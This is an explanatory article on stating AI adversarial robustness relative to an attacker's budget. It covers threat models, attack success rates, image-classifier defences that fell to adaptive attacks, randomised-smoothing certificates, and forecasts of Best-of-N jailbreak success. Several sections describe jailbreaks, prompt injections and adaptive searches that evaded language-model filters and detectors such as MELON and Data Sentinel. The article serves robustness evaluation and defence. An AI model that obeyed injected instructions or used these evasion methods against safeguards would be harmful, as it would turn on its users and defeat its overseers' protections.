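# Stating the adversarial robustness of AI models relative to an attacker's budget

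## What an attacker budget is

An AI model is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving as intended while someone tries to make it fail. A robust spam filter, for example, still catches a message whose sender reworded it to slip through. Early work on such attacks, in the 2000s, dealt with spam filters and detectors of computer worms. The field, called adversarial machine learning, has since spread to image recognition and chatbots. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one of their examples, vision systems classified altered images of stop signs as speed limit signs.

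No model withstands an attacker who may do anything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that such an attacker could flip bits in the network's weights, corrupt the data on its way to the model, or change a picture so heavily that it shows something else. Anyone who designs a defence therefore has to restrict the attacker before claiming that the defence is robust. The attacker budget is the limit on what an attacker may change, try or spend, under which a robustness claim is supposed to hold. Effort, by contrast, is what an attacker actually uses. If an attacker has a budget of 100 attempts and succeeds on the third, the effort is three attempts.

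### The basic terms

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. For example, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary account who wants a chatbot to write a computer virus, knows roughly how its filters work, and can send a hundred messages. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute, because nobody can tell which attacks count against it.

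The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacker goals achieved in a test. If testers pursue 100 forbidden requests and get answers to 40, the ASR is 40 per cent. ASR@k is the share achieved within k attempts. Usage varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the ASR as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and treat the step from counting attacks to counting goals as a separate choice. Suppose that testers make ten attempts on each of 100 goals and that exactly one attempt per goal succeeds. The ASR is 10 per cent if they count attempts and 100 per cent if they count goals.

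A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a second model that reads each answer and blocks instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as a forbidden request written as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user. For example, a web page might contain a line telling an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. (NIST's glossary uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the hidden kind "indirect".) A jailbreaker only needs to query the model, whereas a prompt injector needs to control a document the model will later read, so testing a model against one of these attackers provides no evidence about the other.

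### Four kinds of budget

The oldest kind of budget in the research literature limits how much the attacker may change an input. The tester starts from a natural input, such as a photograph, and permits only altered versions within a small distance ε of it. On one common measure of distance, no single pixel may change by more than ε. A change this small is assumed to preserve the true content, so a correct model should give the same answer as before. This budget does not suit every task. Carlini and colleagues note, for example, that an attacker disguising malware can rewrite any amount of its code as long as it still works.

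A limit on attempts caps the number of tries an attacker gets, usually counted as queries to the model. Tries are easy to count, and a company that serves a model over the internet can partly enforce the limit. But the limit doesn't account for the effort behind each try, which can range from a few seconds of typing to a long automated search.

An attacker may also have limited computation, working hours or money. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two language models are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an ASR of 100 per cent, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. The paper proposes counting the arithmetic operations the attack uses, including those of any auxiliary model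 that helps write it. This measure is closer to what security engineers have long called a system's work factor.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This appears to contradict Ehghaghi and colleagues, but the two works use different budgets. The 2018 paper limits how much an attacker may change an input, so robustness depends on whether a misleading input exists within the permitted distance, however long it takes to find. Carlini and colleagues accordingly tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Ehghaghi and colleagues consider what a breach costs and whether the attacker would find it worth the price. Needing ten months for an attack might deter someone whom ten seconds would not, and only a spending budget accounts for that difference.

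Finally, a budget limits the attacker's access and knowledge. The NIST taxonomy lists four forms of access to generative models: control of some training data, the ability to query the model, control of documents or other resources that the model will read, and control of the model's parameters. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing of its workings, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which has the defender assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Similarly, *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability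 to query the model.

Access has no natural unit, so a claim describes it in words. Access also determines how much the other limits restrict the attacker. An attacker who has the weights can run a private copy of the model, so a cap of a hundred queries on the public service no longer restricts them. For this sort of reason, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes capability in terms of what the attacker knows, which constraints apply, and how much computation the attack requires.

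### Vulnerability at a budget

Fix the system, the harmful outcome and the attacker's access. Let a stand for an attack, c(a) for its cost, and p(a) for the probability that it succeeds on a goal drawn from some stated collection of goals. An attack here is a whole plan. It includes any retries, and it may adapt itself to each goal. The vulnerability of the system at budget b is then

V(b) = max { p(a) : c(a) ≤ b }

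or in words, the highest success probability over all attacks that cost at most b. The cost can be a distance, a number of attempts, a number of hours or a sum of money.

The standard measure for image classifiers is a special case. For each natural input x with correct label y, Carlini and colleagues look for the altered input x′ within distance ε that produces the greatest loss (a number for how wrong the model's answer is). They then average these worst losses over all inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is V(ε), the share of inputs for which an ideal attacker with budget ε can get a wrong answer from the model.

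V(b) can never fall as b grows, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts can also carry out any plan that needs only ten. A plot of attack success against budget is a robustness curve. Evaluators can also fix a success rate and find the budget needed to reach it. Researchers have defined such inverse measures for several units. Carlini and colleagues give the average size of the smallest change that produces an error. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) defines Budget@τ as the predicted number of attempts at which the success rate reaches τ, so Budget@90% is the number needed to succeed on nine harmful requests in ten. Ehghaghi and colleagues report the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. They record infinity for an attack that never reaches half, but their tests stop at ten attempts,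 so infinity shows only that ten were too few.

Testing gives only a lower bound on vulnerability, V(b), because evaluators may miss the most successful attack that a budget of b can buy. Suppose that only three attacks exist, with invented figures. One costs $1 and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, another costs $50 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the third costs $1,000 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. V($100) is then 20 per cent and V($1,000) is 70 per cent. Evaluators who have $1,000 but never think of the third attack will report 20 per cent at that budget, which is 50 points too low even if they measured the other two attacks correctly.

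Evaluators also cannot try every attack. For small changes to an image, a complete search is possible in principle, but Carlini and colleagues note that exact computation is usually intractable. For requests in ordinary language, there is no complete list to search. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, but can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who was attacking, how hard they tried and, above all, whether they designed adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original reports had put attack success near zero. The NIST taxonomy also warns that current evaluations may miss what attackers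 with more time, resources or luck could do.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds, however much effort the attacker makes. It therefore gives an upper bound on V(b), whereas a test gives a lower bound. Certificates are narrow, however. The proofs that Carlini and colleagues surveyed in 2019 covered only small changes to a specific set of examples and guaranteed nothing about other inputs.

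The true success probability of any attack that somebody tried is a lower bound on V(b), but the measured ASR is only an estimate of that probability. The estimate can be too high by chance, and this is more likely when evaluators try many attacks and report the one that scored best. The judge can also err. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge, which may be a person, a program that matches words or another language model, from the criterion of harm that the judge is supposed to apply. A lenient judge that counts vague or useless answers as successes will produce an ASR above the real vulnerability. Running more trials reduces the error from chance but not the error from leniency.

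### What a complete claim contains

*Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. A complete claim therefore has six parts.

It names the system and its version. The system includes more than the model. Chouldechova and colleagues count the developer's standing instructions and the degree of randomness in the answers among the settings that govern how a system responds. Likewise, a model tested with its filters off is a different system from the same model with them on.

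It defines the harmful outcome, meaning the goals the testers pursued and the standard for judging success. This definition has to be relevant as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that one could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". That definition would be exact, but it would measure nothing anyone cares about.

The attacker's access and knowledge come next, followed by the budget and its unit. Without the budget, readers may make invalid comparisons, such as between a success rate after one attempt and a success rate after fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new drug with the three-year rate under the old one.

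The claim then gives the success probability with its uncertainty. Researchers seem most likely to omit the uncertainty, if neighbouring fields are a guide. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In their own survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result with the target model, the judge, the assumed access and the number of attempts. Where a study left these out, they kept only a weaker, qualitative claim.

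The last item is the date of the test, since both the system and the set of known attacks may change afterward. According to NIST, an evaluation measures vulnerability at one particular moment.

The bare sentence "model X is robust" contains none of this beyond half of a name. A complete version might run as follows, with every detail and number invented:

> In tests that ended on 14 March 2026, model X, version 2.1, with its output filter on, gave usable help with a phishing campaign on 6 of 200 test requests (3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 6 per cent). Two reviewers judged usability against a written standard. A team of three attackers had an ordinary account and a full description of the safeguards, but no access to the weights. They had 100 attempts per request and 80 working hours in all.

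If another team later succeeds on half of the requests with 1,000 attempts at each, it has learned something useful about model X but has not refuted this paragraph. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to image classifiers, where an attack that exceeds a defence's stated limits is worth publishing but does not break the defence. If the other team succeeds on half of the requests within the 100 attempts and the 80 hours, the paragraph is still a correct record of what happened in March. But readers will have inferred from it that attackers with this budget succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, and the new result refutes that inference. A developer who wants to claim that figure as an upper limit needs either a certificate or some reason to think that the team of three found nearly the best attack possible within their budget.

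## Image classifiers: limits on the change, and defences that failed under stronger attack

Certificates and thorough attacks are most advanced for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Most results come from two collections of test pictures. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

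### What a limit of 8/255 permits

A computer usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker raise or lower each of the picture's 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3) by up to eight steps. For example, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The altered picture looks the same to a person as the original.

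The size of a change depends on the norm, a rule for turning thousands of small changes into one number. The limit of 8/255 uses the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), which counts only the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers or pixels changed at all.

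Each of the two most common limits allows changes that the other forbids. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker who changes only one number in the image move it by 127 steps, while the 8/255 limit allows eight. But an attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by eight steps makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

A model can therefore be robust under one norm and fragile under another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports the robust accuracy of a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, which is the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy was 66.5 per cent at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 64.2 per cent at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, but only 9.1 per cent at an ℓ1 limit of 12, which is enough to switch twelve numbers from 0 to 255.

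All of these limits exclude changes that a real attacker might prefer. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves the edges of objects, and many pixels there change by far more than eight steps. A printed patch that covers a small part of the scene also breaks the limit, because the attacker can colour it in any way. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* treats this last case more as a check on the evaluation than as a realistic threat. If an attack fails even with no limit on the change, something is wrong with the attack.

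### The evaluator's own effort

With an ideal attacker, robust accuracy at ε equals 1 − V(ε). Evaluators have only the attacks they can think of and run, so their figure may be too high. Most evaluators search step by step, using the gradient at each step to find the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's loss fastest. The strength of the search depends on the number of steps, the number of restarts from different starting points, and how far the evaluators adapted it to the defence. These factors make up a second budget, which a claim such as "50 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255" omits.

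*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* shows how much the second budget matters. It reports re-tests of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had all claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, and none had offered a certificate. The re-testers kept each designer's ε and ran the attack for 100 to 10,000 steps, as many as the search needed to converge.

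Seven of the nine defences turned out to work by spoiling the gradient. Some rounded off pixel values, some transformed the image at random, and some passed it through a very long chain of computation. In each case the gradient no longer pointed anywhere useful and the search stalled, although misleading images still existed within the limit. With attacks adapted to these obstacles, the re-testers broke six of the seven completely and one in part. For four of them the paper gives both the designers' figure and its own:

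| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse re-coding of pixel values, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redrawing the image with a generative model, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image, ImageNet, ℓ2 limit | over 60% | 0% |

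The paper that introduced the random-resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack, which took more of the possible transformations into account, as "computationally impossible". Researchers who re-tested the defence carried out that attack. The paper on another defence, which switches off parts of the network at random, used a single-step attack. A longer search that averaged over the randomness reduced that defence's robust accuracy to zero at a limit of 0.031.

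The re-testers could not substantially lower the claims for the remaining two defences. Both use adversarial training, in which the designers generate misleading images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. One kept 47 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.031. The other's designers had claimed only 16 per cent at about half that limit, because they had attacked their own defence properly, and the re-test found 15 per cent.

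In the table, the re-coding defence did worse with adversarial training (30 per cent) than adversarial training alone (47 per cent). Its designers had trained it against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Adversarial training has also held up in later tests, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change left out of the training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

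*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists five signs that a search has failed:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time.
- Random guessing finds misleading images where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger ε doesn't produce more successes.

Most of the five signs follow from the fact that V(b) never falls as the budget grows, so any drop in success must come from the search. Some researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof of a sound evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of a spoiled gradient, so a defence can show none of them and still score well only because the attack was weak.

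### Adaptive tests that still fell short

Designers responded to the early failures by running adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost none did this in 2017, but about a third of the defences in the 2018 re-tests had faced an adaptive attack, and by 2020 nearly all new defences had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the new defences were any better. They picked thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and attacked them under the limits and white-box access that the designers had specified.

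Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences. Their attacks reduced each defence's robust accuracy to substantially below the reported figure, and most fell to the level of an undefended model. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was bad. But Tramèr and colleagues published the result for every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards.

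Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Several had a more serious fault, because they guided the search with a numerical score that could be high even when the model was not close to a mistake. With such a score, even a perfect search can fail, and running ten times as many steps will not help. Tramèr and colleagues mostly succeeded with well-known techniques and simpler attacks than the designers had used. Since no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". One of the thirteen defences deliberately spoiled the gradient, two years after the earlier re-tests had shown that this doesn't work.

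### Twelve defences for language models

Chatbots have no natural counterpart to ε. An attacker can write any text, so the evaluator's effort is often the only budget in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that designers of language-model defences were repeating the mistakes made with image classifiers. The designers usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search that used little computation and was not adapted to the defence.

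The reported attack success rate (ASR) was near zero for most of the twelve re-tested defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some use a hidden test that an attack should trigger. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the ASR rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacks evaded it in every case.

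Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI assistant reads material that may contain a prompt injection. They compared its standard injection, whose wording never changes, with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per task. They ran both attacks themselves, so the fixed-attack figures below are not the designers' own claims. Each cell gives the ASR of the fixed attack, then that of the search.

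| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
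| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The fixed attack scores zero in every row of the GPT-5 Mini column, including the row for the model with no defence. A designer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would measure perfect robustness even if the defence did nothing.

The same column is also some reason for caution about the paper's conclusion that none of the defences is robust. At 800 queries, Spotlighting made a real difference, reducing the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would eliminate this difference, but they did not test this. They wanted to learn whether each defence fails, and they say explicitly that they were not studying how hard it is to break. Some of the apparent protection also came with worse performance on ordinary tasks, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro completed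 39 per cent with PIGuard and 74 per cent without it.

Tests of MELON give a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless dummy request, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, a search without information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With the published description and the code, the attacker succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

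Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The human result pools the work of hundreds of people, so it overstates what one attacker would achieve. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. Still, a designer relying on the search alone would have missed attacks in nearly a third of the scenarios.

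### Fixing the effort by convention

Defences tested with different attacks can't be compared directly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to adjust. It ranks models by robust accuracy at one ε for each dataset and norm. For ℓ∞, ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

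Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 models from RobustBench and the designers' own releases, using 1,000 images for each. At the ℓ∞ limits, the best of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had a robust accuracy of 67.8 per cent, and the best of the ten ImageNet models had 53.9 per cent. RobustBench may list stronger models, since this was only a sample. But after more than a decade of research, the best CIFAR-10 model in the sample still got about a third of the images wrong when an attacker could make changes that people barely notice.

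AutoAttack fixes which attacks are run but not how much computation they use. Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward pass through a network as one query. At the ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack used from 192 queries for the weakest of 13 models to 6,691 for one of the strongest, because it continues to the next attack only where the previous ones failed. Using the same attacks on every defence also conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that each defence needs an attack of its own. AutoAttack stops designers from choosing a conveniently weak test, but a defence that happened to block these four attacks would still get a score that overstated its robustness.

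Robust accuracy at a single ε also doesn't show how quickly robustness declines at larger limits. Two CIFAR-10 models in the sample had robust accuracies of 71.1 and 58.9 per cent at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, but the second was more robust at larger limits. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

They propose estimating the whole robustness curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search once per image for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. If the smallest changes found for four images are 3, 6, 9 and 12 steps, robust accuracy is 75 per cent at a limit of 5 steps, 50 per cent at 8 and zero at 12.

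No one attack finds the smallest change for every image, so the method combines several and divides a fixed number of queries among them. Scionis and colleagues built combinations for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, using 17 of the models to decide which attacks should get the most queries and the other 13 to test the results. They compared the estimated curves with the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks could produce. With 12,000 queries, the combinations came at least as close to that curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 models for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. AutoAttack normally gives only one point on the curve, so they ran it at about ten limits and drew straight lines between the results, which may account for some of the smaller differences.

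At RobustBench's own ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack has a slight advantage. The new combinations matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and their estimates of robust accuracy were on average 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's. They are more useful for saving effort. More queries can only lower a model's estimated curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model and stop. However, all the attacks in the pool rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method unreliable for defences that spoil the gradient, the kind that misled evaluators in 2018.

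### Certificates from random noise

A better attack could lower every figure given so far. Cohen and colleagues set out to produce figures that no attack can lower. Their method, randomised smoothing, starts from any existing classifier. To classify an image, the system makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every number in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When σ is 0.5, about a third of the numbers move by more than 127 steps, so the noise is far larger than the changes an attacker would make.

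Let A be the most common class. Suppose that the classifier gives this answer for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and that no other class gets more than a share p_B. The system's answer then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 size is less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. Take σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, so that p_B is at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. This gives

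R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula comes from working out the worst that an attacker could do. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The classifier labels 99 per cent of the original cloud as A, and the danger depends on where the other 1 per cent lies. In the worst case, all of it lies in the direction of the attack, behind a flat boundary. A flat boundary that cuts off exactly 1 per cent of the cloud is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

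If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards this boundary, the share of copies classified as A falls to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. A change of 0.5 reduces it to 91 per cent, and 1.0 to 63 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent at 1.16. Below that distance A still has a majority, so no other class can win. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because for any larger change some classifier with the same shares gives a different answer. A particular network may still withstand larger changes than its certificate covers.

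Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can make as small as they like by taking more samples. To be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.99, for example, the defender has to run the classifier on at least 688 noisy copies of the image, and it has to label all of them A.

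The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report these results for the best σ they found at each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the system is correct and provably stable at radius 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. Apart from sampling error, V(0.5) on this set of images is therefore at most 51 per cent. That 51 per cent includes the 33 per cent of images that the system gets wrong without any attack.

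The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's effort, but only for changes within the certified radius. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an ℓ2 change of 1.16, spread evenly, moves each of them by less than 1/255. RobustBench's limit allows every number to move by 4/255, which is an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, or five times the certified radius. A slight rotation can also exceed the radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and others meant to break certified defences. If the proof and software are correct, such an attack can succeed only by exceeding the certified radius, apart from rare sampling errors. The certificate would then still be true, but the system would have misread the image.

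Certificates are even harder to obtain for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* attributes this to the size of the models and the complexity of natural language. It is also harder to define a distance between texts that reflects their meaning. Two pictures that differ by a few steps per pixel almost always show the same thing, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and rewording it completely can leave the meaning unchanged.

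## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

A budget counted in tries avoids the problem of measuring the distance between texts. Suppose that an attacker sends a language model the same forbidden request again and again, that each try succeeds with probability p, and that no try affects any other. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

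1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 per cent after ten tries, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 460. Ten tries are almost ten times as likely to succeed as one. Later tries add less because the attacker is more likely to have succeeded already.

### Why the average rate is not enough

The formula describes a single request, but ASR@1 is the average success rate across all the requests in a test. Putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer whenever the rates differ. If half of the requests have p = 2 per cent and the other half have p = 0, ASR@1 is still 1 per cent. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 87 per cent of the first half and none of the second, so ASR@100 is about 43 per cent. More tries can never raise the success rate above 50 per cent.

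In a more extreme case, a model always complies with 1 per cent of requests and never with the rest. Its ASR stays at 1 per cent however many tries the attacker makes. For a given ASR@1, success grows fastest when every request has the same rate, because then every try has a chance of succeeding. If tries are independent, the simple formula therefore gives the highest possible ASR@k, and the lowest possible value is ASR@1 itself.

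### The power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, up to 10,000 times, with random changes to its form. The attack does not use the results of failed tries to choose later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when each was sent once in plain form. The attack success rate (ASR) was 41 per cent within 100 varied tries and 78 per cent within 10,000.

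Plotted against the number of tries N, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b are fitted to each model. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor, so a tester can extrapolate from a short test to a long one. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 text tries and predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

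This was an observed pattern without a derivation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives a similar law from the differences between requests. It gives each request a fixed success rate θ and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have rates very close to zero. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over all requests gives, for large N,

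1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When ASR is close to 100 per cent, this is nearly the same as the formula of Hughes and colleagues.

The hardest requests determine the exponent α. After N tries, the requests that have failed every time are mostly those with per-try success rates below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with rates below a small number x is proportional to x^α, so setting x = 1/N shows that the share still unsuccessful after N tries falls roughly as N^(−α). The chance that any one request fails on every try falls exponentially with N, but the average over all requests falls more slowly because the remaining requests are increasingly hard.

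In one of the paper's experiments, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly varied the text had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. With these values, the formula gives an ASR@1000 of 90 per cent, compared with a measured 92.6 per cent. A second attack, which used a specially trained language model, had α = 0.16. Its fitted curve implies success on 27 per cent of first tries, compared with 15 per cent for random variation. But random variation was ahead by the fifteenth try, and at 1,000 tries the trained attacker had reached 75.2 per cent.

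### Forecasting from small samples

To make a forecast, the tester runs n tries on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the measured ASR@n:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Solving for N gives Budget@τ, the number of tries needed to reach a success rate τ:

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

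For example, let 20 per cent of requests hold out after 100 tries, and let α be 0.5. Budget@90% is then 100 × 2² = 400 tries, and Budget@95% is 100 × 4² = 1,600. If α is 0.25 instead, the two budgets become 1,600 and 25,600. An error in α therefore matters far more at high success rates. (The paper remarks that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

The paper tested the forecasts on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination, it ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true curve, then drew 100 of those tries per request and used them to predict ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was about 6 points.

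A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the independent-tries formula, was wrong by 12 points on average. It assumes that a request that fails 100 times in a row will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

There is less evidence for Budget@τ itself. From 200 tries per request, the method predicted that three combinations would reach 95 per cent success after 466, 382 and 197 tries. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but the furthest was only about two and a half times the 200 tries it was based on, so they give little support to a forecast of, say, 50,000 tries.

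The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. Some of the others had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. The fitted α and β apply only to one attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

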